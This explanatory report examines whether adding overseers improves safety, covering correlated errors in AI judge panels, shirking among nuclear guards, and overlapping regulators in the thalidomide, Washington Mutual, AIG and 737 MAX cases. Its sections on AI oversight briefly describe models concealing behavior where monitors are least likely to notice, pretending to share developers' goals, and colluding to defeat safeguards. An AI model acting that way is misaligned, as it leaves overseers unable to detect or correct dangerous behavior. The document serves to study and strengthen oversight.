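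The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Under the formula for the effective number of reviewers, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other collections of sentences, the best single judge beat the panel, though identifying the best judge requires knowing the correct answers.

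Unanimous votes were also less trustworthy than they looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been about 0.02%. On another 22 items every judge was wrong but their answers differed, which would have given a person looking at the votes some warning.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce their shared errors. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same company and 0.39 when they came from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

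The models may share some sensible readings of the sentences that differ from the majority's and aren't really mistakes, but these can't explain much of the result. When Kohli looked only at items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth just 2.67 judges. On a separate task with fixed correct answers, it was worth 1.99.

It is less clear which of the three causes is at work. Kohli found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. But he measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, whereas Eckhardt and Lee's theory is about what is hard for the reviewers themselves. Some items may be easy for people but hard for every model. Similar training could produce this pattern, which would make the first and third causes difficult to separate. If many of the items that are hard for the models are easy for people,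 adding a person to the panel should help more than adding a tenth model.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to check labels for online shopping, found a similar limit. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a family already on the panel. A panel can still be useful when its effective number of judges is small, since this one clearly did better than every judge in it. Kohli's main panel, by contrast, barely matched its best member.

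### Exam questions and hidden dangers

None of these studies measured how often two AI reviewers both overlook dangerous behavior in a model, which is the number that matters most for oversight. A reviewer taking an exam is given the questions, but a reviewer testing the chemistry model has to think of them. Two AI reviewers that make identical mistakes on an exam might still try different ways of getting the model to explain how to make poison. Two that do well on different parts of an exam might both only ask the model directly.

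Release decisions are also scored differently from multiple-choice tests. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree. If the only question is whether a release is dangerous, two reviewers who miss the danger will always agree that it is safe. Kim and colleagues' 60% therefore can't be used as the chance of a joint miss. The correlations from Kohli's panel can't be put directly into the formulas for release decisions either, because errors in reading sentences include false alarms as well as misses.

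Results may also be worse in oversight than on exams, because nobody chose the exam questions to deceive the judges. A criminal who wants the recipe for a poison will keep rephrasing the request until something works, and a model that conceals its behavior may do so in whatever way its monitors are least likely to notice. A blind spot that covers 1% of ordinary cases could therefore account for most of the harm.

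The models in these studies were also older than the frontier models of late 2026. If mistakes keep becoming more similar as accuracy rises, newer judges may be worth even fewer independent votes than Kohli's. But this is an extrapolation, and a developer could try to train a judge to make different mistakes.

Human reviewers may make more independent errors than AI models do. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison is biased in people's favor because their own majority decided which answers were correct. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing from pooled labels, so the estimate does not show how much the errors of ten particular people would overlap.

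Knight and Leveson's students show that people share misconceptions too. We would most like to know how often a person and an AI model miss the same danger. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a person who rechecks an AI system's work shares none of its components, but both may still miss the same hard cases. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would do better.

### Seven safety techniques and seven ways to fail

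Shared weaknesses can also affect the methods that developers use to make models safe in the first place. Dung and Mai compared seven such techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- **Cost:** developers won't accept the expense or loss of performance.
- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- **Early deception:** a model starts pretending to share its developers' goals early in training.
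- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat the safeguard.
- **Spreading misbehavior:** training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- **Hard checking:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalization:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Where it may fail |
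|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favors the ones they prefer | All except cost and collusion |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers using written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except early deception; cost is unclear |
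| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change patterns inside the model linked to traits such as honesty | Early deception and bad generalization |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the result | Cost and bad generalization |

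The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into companies' existing training, but they share nearly all their weaknesses, so a developer that uses all three may be much less protected than it thinks. Adding representation engineering would probably help more than adding another kind of feedback, because it could still work in several conditions where feedback fails.

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They did not train models with each technique and count how often the techniques failed together. The table also omits how likely each condition is and how likely a technique is to fail when the condition arises, so readers cannot use it to calculate how correlated the failures are. Two techniques that share five weaknesses could fail together less often than two that share only one, if the five rarely matter and the one matters constantly.

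Some of the table's entries are also debatable. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as vulnerable to neither. They are most hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, since each seems to work where the other is weak. Both may still fail if good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations, and it is not yet known whether debate works in practice.

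## When does a second overseer make the first less careful?

Overseers can also miss the same danger because each expects another to catch it. Much of the theory comes from a debate over guards at nuclear sites.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make a site less secure in three ways. A new guard might cause the whole force to fail, all the guards might work less hard, or managers might take more risks because they felt protected.

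Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's article at length, including his explanation of why engineers had neglected the second problem. A machine's spare parts are usually "unaware of each other's existence", but guards and agencies know who else is on duty.

### When the extra guard is the threat

A guard who secretly works for the attackers can open a gate or switch off an alarm, and the honest guards may then be useless. If one guard in 200 would do this, a force of ten has about a 5% chance of including at least one such guard, and a force of 50 has a 22% chance. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* gives the example of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. Sikh bodyguards remained in her security unit after she ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984, and two of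 them killed her that October.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied to Sagan in the same issue of the journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He agreed that more guards make an insider more likely but added that a large force can survive one more easily. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the fight becomes four against four, whereas with 20 guards it becomes 19 against four. A larger force also has enough people to keep two present for every critical task, and the guards of Russia's nuclear weapons use three.

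Whether adding overseers helps depends on whether one dishonest person is enough to cause the disaster. An AI evaluator who hides a danger can't stop the other evaluators from reporting it, so adding evaluators helps. But one dishonest person with deep access might be enough to steal a model, and the honest evaluators' tests wouldn't prevent that.

### Two guards or twenty?

The second mechanism, which Sagan called social shirking, is also known as diffusion of responsibility. Each person does less because others are also responsible. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* connects it to research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. The paper also describes a related effect, pluralistic ignorance, in which each bystander sees that nobody else looks worried and concludes that nothing is wrong. This can happen even if nobody is lazy. An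 outside evaluator who gets a strange test result might dismiss it because the developer's safety team seems calm, while the safety team is calm because the evaluator has not complained.

NASA's Genesis spacecraft may be an example. It crashed on its return to Earth in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that the mistake got through partly because there were so many reviewers, and thinks that fewer would have had a better chance of finding it. This is only a guess, since the reviewers may have worked hard and all relied on the same misleading drawing, in which case having fewer of them would not have helped.

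Sagan used a simple model to show how bad shirking could get. One guard working alone is 75% effective, and each guard who joins cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the effectiveness of the force is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

where n is the number of guards and e is the effectiveness of each. Two guards are each 60% effective, and together they stop 84% of attacks. With three guards the figure is slightly lower, at 83%. With six, each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero, and so has that of the force.

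Bunn replied that this result depends on the subtraction. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards. With a multiplier of 0.95, it comes very close to 100%. Bunn also drew a curve for a large site where a lone guard is only 10% effective. Each guard becomes more effective as the force grows to ten, then slowly becomes less effective as more are added.

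| Guards | Everyone loses 15 points per newcomer | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Improve up to ten, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Bunn wrote that with a multiplier of 0.85, effectiveness eventually declines but never collapses. That is true up to 15 guards, where his chart stops, but 20 guards would stop about half of attacks and 30 would stop only 18%. Any fixed percentage loss will make a large enough force useless. With a multiplier of 0.95, though, 50 guards would still stop 96% of attacks, so the limit might never matter in practice.

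Bunn thought multiplication was more plausible because many sites worldwide have large guard forces, which suggests that experienced managers don't find the sixth guard ruinous. This is weak evidence, since attacks are so rare that a manager could have a useless guard force for decades without finding out.

A second overseer may also make the first more willing to act. Guards at some American nuclear plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned. With more colleagues, they might stay and fight. Similarly, a reviewer who is alone in doubting the release of an AI model may keep quiet, but speak up if a second reviewer has the same doubt.

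Bunn also gave reasons for a decline other than shirking. A site that needs more guards quickly may give existing guards longer hours, hire new ones after weaker background checks and shorter training, or hold down pay. Interviews suggested that all of this happened at some plants after regulators ordered tighter security in response to the 2001 attacks.

Nobody had public data on which curve was right, so Bunn proposed collecting some from exercises. American nuclear sites already staged mock attacks with equipment similar to laser tag, so researchers could compare how forces of different sizes performed. However, guards know when they are in an exercise, so they are unlikely to shirk during it. Bunn recognized this and wanted researchers to account for it. He also wanted teams independent of the guards to design the exercises, because guards might not seriously consider the possibility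 that they shirk.

He also questioned whether a single percentage was a useful measure. A force that reliably defeats three attackers may lose to ten, so extra guards can help against a large attack even if they add nothing against a small one. Likewise, another AI evaluator might add nothing on familiar dangers but help find one that is unusually well hidden.

### Leaving the work to someone else

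Sagan and Bunn both assumed a rate at which guards relax. An economic model can derive it from what each person gains by working hard. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, considers a team whose members all check the same system for errors. If everyone misses an error, the system crashes and each member pays a penalty B. Each member chooses a miss rate m to minimize

(chance of an error) × m₁m₂…mₙ × B + cost of that member's effort

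A careful colleague makes a crash less likely, so each member gains less from checking. Cheng proves that each member's miss rate therefore rises as the team grows. Whether the team as a whole gets worse depends on how quickly further care becomes harder.

Suppose that halving the miss rate always takes the same amount of extra effort, whether from 40% to 20% or from 20% to 10%, and that a reviewer working alone would put in enough effort to miss only 20% of dangers. Two equally careful reviewers would each miss 45%, and three would each miss 58%. In both cases, the chance that all of them miss a danger is still 20%. Together the reviewers do only as much work as one would alone, and the release is no safer.

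If each halving of the miss rate takes twice as much effort as the last, two reviewers will both miss 11.7% of dangers and three will all miss 8.9%. This is better than one reviewer but much worse than the 4% and 0.8% that Landau's multiplication gives. The team does worse than a single reviewer only if each halving is easier than the last, as it might be for a tester who has already built the software for a thorough search.

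These figures assume independent errors, in which case the pair does worse than one careful reviewer once each misses more than 45% of dangers. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.44, as in the earlier example of similar reviewers, that threshold falls to 32%.

In Cheng's model, reviewers are penalized only if nobody catches the danger, which makes it safe for them to relax. If two reviewers also bore only half the penalty each, the pair would miss 40% of dangers under the first assumption about effort. But if each bore the full penalty for any danger they missed, including one their colleague caught, neither would relax and both would miss a danger only 4% of the time. A second overseer is therefore much less likely to make the first careless if the first is penalized for missing dangers that the second catches.

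Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* models a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task. A second agency can help her when the agencies don't share her goals. It helps less if even one agency's goals are fairly close to hers, and several agencies may then achieve less than one would alone.

A second overseer can plausibly make the first less careful when the first shares the leader's goal. Such an agency will do the work if nobody else can, but once another agency has the same task, it can hope to get the result without the effort. An agency that doesn't care about the result has no such reason to wait for someone else.

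For frontier AI, Ting's result suggests that an outside reviewer adds most when a company's own reviewers care more about releasing the model than the public would want. An internal safety team and a nonprofit evaluator that both badly want to prevent a disaster may be more tempted to rely on each other. This is a reason to check how much work each one does, however sincere they are.

Ting also finds that a second agency can be unnecessary if the leader can take the task away from the first, presumably because the threat of losing the task is enough to keep the first agency working. A government has no similar power over a developer's safety team, because it did not give the team its job.

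### Taking more risk because there is a backup

Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people respond to a new protection by behaving more dangerously. He cites research that found laws requiring childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. Downer's example is an Airbus that flew into trees at an air show in Habsheim, France, in 1988. Some people blamed the pilot for trusting the plane's computer to get him out of trouble, but he denied this and blamed a faulty altimeter.

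Sagan's main example is the Challenger accident. Each joint in the shuttle's boosters had two rubber O-rings, the second there to hold back hot gas if the first leaked, but in the cold both rings in one joint failed. The four senior managers at Morton Thiokol who overruled their engineers had at first supported delaying the launch, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. One later recalled that when they considered what would happen if the first ring failed, "the answer was, the secondary O-ring would seat".

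Other accounts emphasize the pressure to launch on schedule, or say that NASA's rules had gradually come to treat a dangerous flaw as acceptable. Sagan presents his explanation as a rival to these, but all three could be true. A manager under pressure to launch wants a reason to think launching is safe, and a backup provides one. The managers' statements are good evidence that the second ring affected their decision, but they don't show that the managers would have delayed the launch if there had been only one ring.

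It is often reasonable to take somewhat more risk when there is a backup. A driver with better brakes can go a little faster and still be safer than before. The danger comes from overestimating the protection. Suppose a developer hires a second reviewer and believes that the share of dangerous models getting through has fallen from 20% to 4%. It could then submit five times as many dangerous models for review and expect the same number to be released. But if the reviewers are similar and 11.1% of dangerous models get past both, as in the earlier example, nearly three times as many will be released as with one reviewer.

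### A simulation of all three mechanisms

Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms, which begins with eight guards at sites that need ten. Managers hire more guards when security seems too low, but they take months to notice a change and then more time to hire.

In the part of the simulation that included the insider problem, managers could properly supervise only ten guards, so hiring more than ten made it easier for terrorists to infiltrate the force. Security rose at first but began to fall before it reached its target. The managers responded by hiring still more guards, which made infiltration worse.

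Shirking alone did not make the system backfire. The force still reached its target but needed more people, and when insiders were also a threat, the extra hiring made that threat worse. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that each guard's effectiveness falls to 70% when a site has 1.2 times as many guards as it needs, and to 55% when it has twice as many or more. If a site needs ten guards and has 12, they do the work of only 8.4 fully effective ones, less than the original ten did. The site would need about 18 guards to make up the loss. So in the model, shirking can do harm when a site adds only a few guards. Enough hiring always overcomes it because effectiveness never falls below 55%, whereas under Sagan's subtraction no amount of hiring would be enough.

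Overcompensation did not make the system backfire either. Managers opened new facilities when security seemed good, but they also used their facilities less when it seemed bad, which partly offset the damage from insiders. Ghaffarzadegan reports the same pattern in the version of the study published in 2008, but adds that over a longer period managers kept expanding until the system was vulnerable to attack. Starting with weaker terrorists delayed this but did not prevent it.

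The simulation helps show how the mechanisms interact, but it contains no data on real guards, and its overcompensation result depends on managers noticing that security has fallen. An AI developer may get no such warning, because reviewers who become less careful will also report fewer problems, which may make the models look safer.

### The burden on the organization being checked

Extra overseers can also make the organization they oversee work worse. In *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, Thomas Schillemans and Mark Bovens collect the problems that scholars expect when an organization has to answer to several bodies. The most obvious is that every overseer needs reports and meetings, which take up the time of senior people who have the least to spare. Overseers may also make conflicting demands, compete to find fault, or discourage managers from trying anything new.

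Scholars disagree about how an organization with too many overseers will behave. Jonathan Koppell describes "multiple accountabilities disorder", in which the organization tries to satisfy everyone, swings between their demands and satisfies nobody. Others fear that it will gain too much freedom by seeking out the most sympathetic overseer. Robert Keohane observed that openly refusing to answer to anyone is hard in a democracy, so a cleverer way to escape accountability is to answer to more people. The extra oversight may also be a ritual that changes nothing.

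Schillemans and Bovens studied large Dutch agencies that answered to a board of commissioners as well as to a ministry. They argue that redundant accountability, usually seen only as a burden, can also improve how an agency is run. Van de Sande and colleagues studied the Dutch National Health Care Institute's work on standards for emergency care, and concluded that answering to several bodies made the institute less efficient but helped it deal with conflicting public values.

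The number of overseers may matter less than whether they agree. Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, gave 270 Dutch regulators realistic scenarios that varied both. Having several overseers and facing conflicting demands each affected how likely the regulators were to seek help or procrastinate, but conflicting demands had the stronger effect. Even a single overseer can make conflicting demands.

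*Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, found that redundant bureaucracy was associated with higher compliance costs for contractors in partnerships between government and business in China.

AI developers have more money than most Dutch agencies, so the cost of extra reports is probably a minor problem for the largest ones. Conflicting demands could be harder to handle. An evaluator may want many people to have deep access to a model, while a government worried about theft may want very few. Resolving this would take time from the developer's security and safety staff, some of whom are also needed to work on the model itself. Another concern is that developers could favor sympathetic overseers, because most outside testing is voluntary and developers can largely choose whom to invite.

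### Are there signs of this in frontier AI?

Research on guards and Dutch agencies can't establish whether overseers of frontier AI become less careful when others are also checking. The best evidence would come from comparing how thoroughly a safety team tests a model with and without knowing that an outsider will test it too. Staff records could show how many hours the team spent testing, but measuring how many flaws it missed would require a trial with deliberately hidden flaws.

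Some conditions for shirking are present. Someone who hears that four outside groups are examining OpenAI's models could easily assume that one of them is checking whether the models help novices make poison, though none has that task. The limits on what Transluce may publish also make its findings less likely to embarrass anyone. If it finds a danger that OpenAI's staff missed in an internal model, the public may never hear about it.

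The evidence of overcompensation is weaker. OpenAI says it invites outside testers to guard against blind spots, which is a sensible reason. The company would be overcompensating only if it tested less or released models sooner because it trusted the outsiders to catch its mistakes, and its statement doesn't show that it did either.

A clearer sign would be a developer citing an outside test as proof of safety when the tester had said it was not. The disagreement over OpenAI's embedded assessors was mostly about how much access they had, not what any test result meant, so it is not an example of this.

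Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives the company's staff more reason to stay careful. If Anthropic's risk team overlooks a danger that METR then finds, people outside the company will probably learn of it, because Anthropic can't veto METR's findings.

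## What happened where regulators overlapped in finance, aviation and medicine?

Finance, aviation and medicine have had overlapping regulators for much longer than AI has, and official inquiries have documented some of the failures in detail. Four well-known cases involve a sedative, a savings bank, an insurance group and an airliner. In each case, it matters whether the overseers examined separate evidence, whether they disagreed, which of them could act, and what followed.

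### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954, and the drug became popular as a sedative that supposedly had no side effects. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, a use that nobody had studied, according to Global Health NOW. In September 1960 the company's American licensee, Merrell, applied to the FDA for permission to sell it. The drug was available in more than 20 countries while the FDA considered the application, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

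Three FDA reviewers examined the application: a chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer, Frances Kelsey. A new drug needed approval from all three, and all three found problems, according to Famous Scientists' *Frances Kelsey*, a popular biography and so weaker evidence than an official record. Approval became automatic after 60 days unless someone blocked it, so Kelsey kept asking for more data. Merrell's representatives badgered her by phone, complained to her superiors and called her complaints "slightly libelous", according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Her superiors let the objection stand, unlike the managers who overruled their engineers before the Challenger launch.

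Kelsey started with no better information than Europeans had. She was working from Merrell's own application, and Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says she had no idea what was happening in Europe. But she insisted on better proof of safety, and the delay gave doctors in other countries time to discover the harm, with reports of birth defects coming in from Germany, Australia and Canada. The drug came off the German market in November 1961, and Merrell withdrew its application four months later.

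WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 babies with severe birth defects in Germany and 17 in the United States. The United States had roughly three times as many people as West Germany, so the German rate would have meant about 8,000 American cases. This crude estimate agrees with the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, which credits Kelsey with saving perhaps thousands of people from death or lifelong disability.

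National regulators each judged thalidomide for their own market. This overlap did not help German families, but it protected Americans because the FDA did not have to allow the drug just because it was sold in Europe. The case does not show how often the FDA wrongly held up safe drugs, however. A reviewer who delayed every new drug for more than a year would also have stopped thalidomide, along with many drugs that patients needed.

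### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, a savings bank that lent heavily to risky borrowers, collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Its main regulator was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured its deposits and could act as a backup examiner.

The two agencies graded the bank separately. The OTS gave it an overall rating based on examinations, while an FDIC examiner assigned full-time to the bank graded the risk to the insurance fund every quarter. These grades come from the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010):

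| Date | FDIC's risk grade (A is best, E is worst) | OTS rating (1 is best, 5 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | B | 2 |
| July 2004 | B/C | 2 |
| June 2007 | C | 2 |
| March 2008 | D | 3 |
| June 2008 | E | 3 |

The FDIC first lowered its grade for the bank more than three years before the OTS changed its rating. In 2005 the FDIC's examiner warned that the bank was riskier than its balance sheet suggested. The lower grade and the warning had almost no effect, because the bank's insurance premium depended on its capital and the OTS rating, not on the FDIC's grade. The bank paid no premium from 2003 to 2006.

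The FDIC also accepted the OTS rating until 2008. Its staff reasoned that borrowers were still repaying their loans, so the risk had not yet become a loss. The FDIC had therefore noticed the danger but judged the overall rating by the same standard as the OTS. This changed after Countrywide, another large lender, nearly collapsed in 2007 and the FDIC built a model of the capital a bank would need in future. Using this model, the FDIC estimated that Washington Mutual needed another $5 billion.

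The FDIC had trouble getting its own evidence. Under a 2002 interagency agreement, it had to show that a bank was at high risk before it could send in extra examiners, but it needed those examiners to find out how risky the bank was. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General called this logic circular. In 2006 the OTS refused the FDIC's request to send in examiners and relented only after about two months. In 2007 it let them in but barred them from the home-loan files, although the FDIC suspected that OTS staff had not reviewed those files properly.

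Even when the FDIC disagreed openly, it could not easily act. To take enforcement action, it ordinarily had to send the OTS a written recommendation, wait 60 days, and then ask its own board, on which the head of the OTS sat. FDIC officials decided it would be easier to persuade the OTS to lower the bank's rating. The dispute first appears in an email of May 8, 2008, and the OTS gave way on September 18, seven days before the bank failed.

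Persuasion took longer than the formal route might have. If the FDIC had sent its recommendation on the day of that first email, the 60 days would have ended in early July, about 11 weeks before the failure. That might have made the collapse more orderly, but it probably couldn't have saved the bank, which already held large amounts of badly underwritten loans.

More evidence might not have helped much either, because OTS examiners had already reported weak lending standards year after year. They made hundreds of findings, but the OTS took no formal enforcement action over them and relied largely on the bank's own system to track whether it had fixed the problems.

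One possible reason is that the bank's fees made up a significant part of the OTS budget. Financial Planning's *Wamu Policing Slammed* quotes an email in which the OTS director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent, asset-wise". The agencies also had different aims. The OTS wanted to keep the bank in business, while the FDIC wanted to deal with it before its value fell further.

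Congressional investigators went further and said the OTS focused more on blocking the FDIC than on regulating the bank, according to American Banker's *Pitiful OTS Blamed for Wamu's Fall*. Senator Carl Levin, who led that investigation, was using the case to argue for a reform bill, so the inspectors general's more measured account is a better guide. The inspectors general criticized the FDIC as well, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*.

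The insurance fund lost nothing because the FDIC arranged the bank's sale to JPMorgan Chase. This outcome was not a success for regulatory overlap, since the agencies agreed on the bank's rating too late to raise its premium before it failed.

### AIG

The insurance group AIG, which had over $1 trillion in assets, nearly collapsed the same month. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner testified that AIG had regulators in 20 American states and more than 130 foreign governments, as well as the OTS. He said that none of them had been adequately aware of what was going on.

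Much of the trouble came from one subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. It sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller promises to pay the buyer if a borrower defaults. Many covered bundles of American home loans. If the value of the bundles or AIG's credit rating fell, the contracts could require AIG to hand over billions of dollars as security, even before anyone had defaulted.

AIG had over 150 supervisors, but not all of them checked its swaps. State regulators examined the insurance companies and looked at the parent company only where it affected them. European regulators looked at the subsidiary's business only where it overlapped with that of its French bank. A law passed in 2000 had exempted the swaps from regulation by the US securities and commodities regulators. That left the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised the whole group only because AIG owned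 a savings bank with $1.1 billion in assets, about 0.1% of the group's total.

OTS officials disagreed about whether they had lacked power or understanding. Finn (2010), the agency's northeastern director, stressed in *Statement of Michael E. Finn* that the law was meant to protect the savings bank and that no agency regulated the swaps. But its acting director, Scott Polakoff, had agreed before Congress that the OTS could have stopped the swaps business in 2004, according to a transcript published by CBS News. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which reviewed the government's rescue, also concluded that the OTS had both the power and the duty to make AIG reduce its risk.

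The evidence for a failure of understanding is stronger. ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?* quotes C. K. Lee, who ran the OTS team responsible for AIG, as saying "We missed the impact" of the collateral terms. He said the agency had viewed the swaps as fairly harmless. According to Finn, AIG's models showed until June 2007 that a loss was only a remote possibility even in the worst case. The credit rating agencies, AIG and its auditor had all generally accepted the models' assumptions, so their agreement did not come from separate judgments of the risk.

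The OTS noticed some of the weaknesses. It reported problems with the subsidiary's risk management in March 2006, asked AIG to reconsider its models in early 2007, and downgraded the group in March 2008. But in December 2005 the subsidiary had already decided on its own to stop selling these swaps because it saw lending standards falling. By then it had $80 billion of commitments, so the OTS's advice about the models came too late to prevent them.

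AIG also had a problem in its life insurers, which state regulators did supervise. The insurers lent out securities in exchange for cash and invested much of that cash in bonds backed by home loans. When the bonds lost value, the firms that had borrowed the securities wanted their cash back just as the swap buyers were demanding theirs. Each problem made the other worse, as in Perrow's account of normal accidents. Regulators could not have seen this interaction by watching one insurer or one contract, however closely. From 2006 the OTS held annual meetings where supervisors could share information, but the meetings did not prevent the crisis.

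The Federal Reserve Bank of New York rescued AIG on September 16, 2008, with a loan of up to $85 billion. The Congressional Oversight Panel criticized the lack of a coherent regulatory structure, but thought that even a better one probably would not have prevented risks that AIG's own managers did not understand. Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that an automated system called MCAS had pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the plane was about to stall.

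The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and foreign authorities largely relied on its work. The FAA had authorized some Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Several governments could therefore approve the plane without any of them thoroughly checking MCAS, part of its flight-control software.

After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA asked a panel of its staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities to review the plane's approval. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess how Boeing proposed to certify it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) adds that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, and that Boeing had put "undue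 pressures" on some of the Boeing employees who held the FAA's authority. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes Boeing as effectively auditing its own design.

A second full examination by a foreign authority might have caught the flaw. But the panel also found that Boeing had withheld key information from regulators and pilots, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), and a foreign examiner who received the same incomplete documents could have made the same mistake. Flight tests with a deliberately broken sensor would have been a better safeguard than a second review of Boeing's documents.

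The foreign authorities were more useful after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on March 11, the day after the crash, and European authorities followed on March 12. The FAA waited until March 13. They all knew that two new planes of the same model had crashed within five months, so they probably differed mainly in how much proof they wanted before acting. Nobody can show that the early groundings saved lives, since they came only a day or two before the American one, but they may have put pressure on the FAA to follow.

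### What the useful overlaps had in common

| Case | Did overseers examine separate evidence? | Did they disagree? | Who could act? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | The FDA began with the company's data; evidence of harm then came from abroad | The FDA withheld a drug that was on sale in over 20 countries | The FDA, within the United States | 17 American cases, compared with over 2,500 in Germany |
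| Washington Mutual | The FDIC made its own analysis but had limited access | Openly only from May 2008 | The OTS; the FDIC only after a slow procedure | The OTS lowered its rating a week before the bank failed |
| AIG | Supervisors mostly examined different parts of the group | The swaps had no real second overseer | The OTS, by its acting director's own account | An $85 billion emergency loan |
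| 737 MAX | Foreign authorities largely relied on the FAA, which relied partly on Boeing | Over grounding, after the second crash | Each authority in its own airspace | 346 deaths, then groundings abroad before the American one |

Regulatory overlap succeeded most clearly with thalidomide, and the early groundings of the 737 MAX were a smaller success. In both cases, a regulator could stop the danger within its own territory without the others' permission. The FDIC lacked that power at Washington Mutual, and no second regulator was responsible for overseeing AIG's swaps.

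Separate evidence also mattered, but the cases support this less directly. Kelsey started with the manufacturer's own application, and the authorities that grounded the plane early probably knew little that the FAA did not. Demanding more proof of safety was enough for them to act differently. The FDIC had its own worrying analysis for years and still agreed with the OTS rating. An overseer with separate evidence may do little good if it judges that evidence by the same standard as the other overseers.

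The other three cases also share an attempt to avoid duplication. Under its agreement with the OTS, the FDIC was to rely on that agency's work as far as possible, to spare banks a second examination. At AIG, the OTS relied on state and foreign regulators for information partly to avoid duplicating their work, and foreign aviation authorities saved work by relying on the FAA. These arrangements were sensible for most banks and planes, where the first examination was good enough, but they did harm when it was not, as Landau would have expected.

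It was also easier to be cautious about the drug than about the bank. A sedative can stay off the market for another year without much harm, and grounding a plane mainly costs money. But a regulator who publicly doubts a bank may start the run on deposits that it fears. This risk excuses the FDIC's hesitation better than its complicated procedures do, and it makes a regulator's right to object on its own more useful in some fields than in others.

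### Costs and errors

Cases like these are poor evidence of what overlap costs when nothing goes wrong. The study of Chinese public-private partnerships by Xiong and colleagues is more direct evidence. It linked redundancy to contractors' compliance costs, which rose nonlinearly. An extra agency did not always add the same amount, so the cost of going from two agencies to three may be a bad guide to the cost of going from six to seven.

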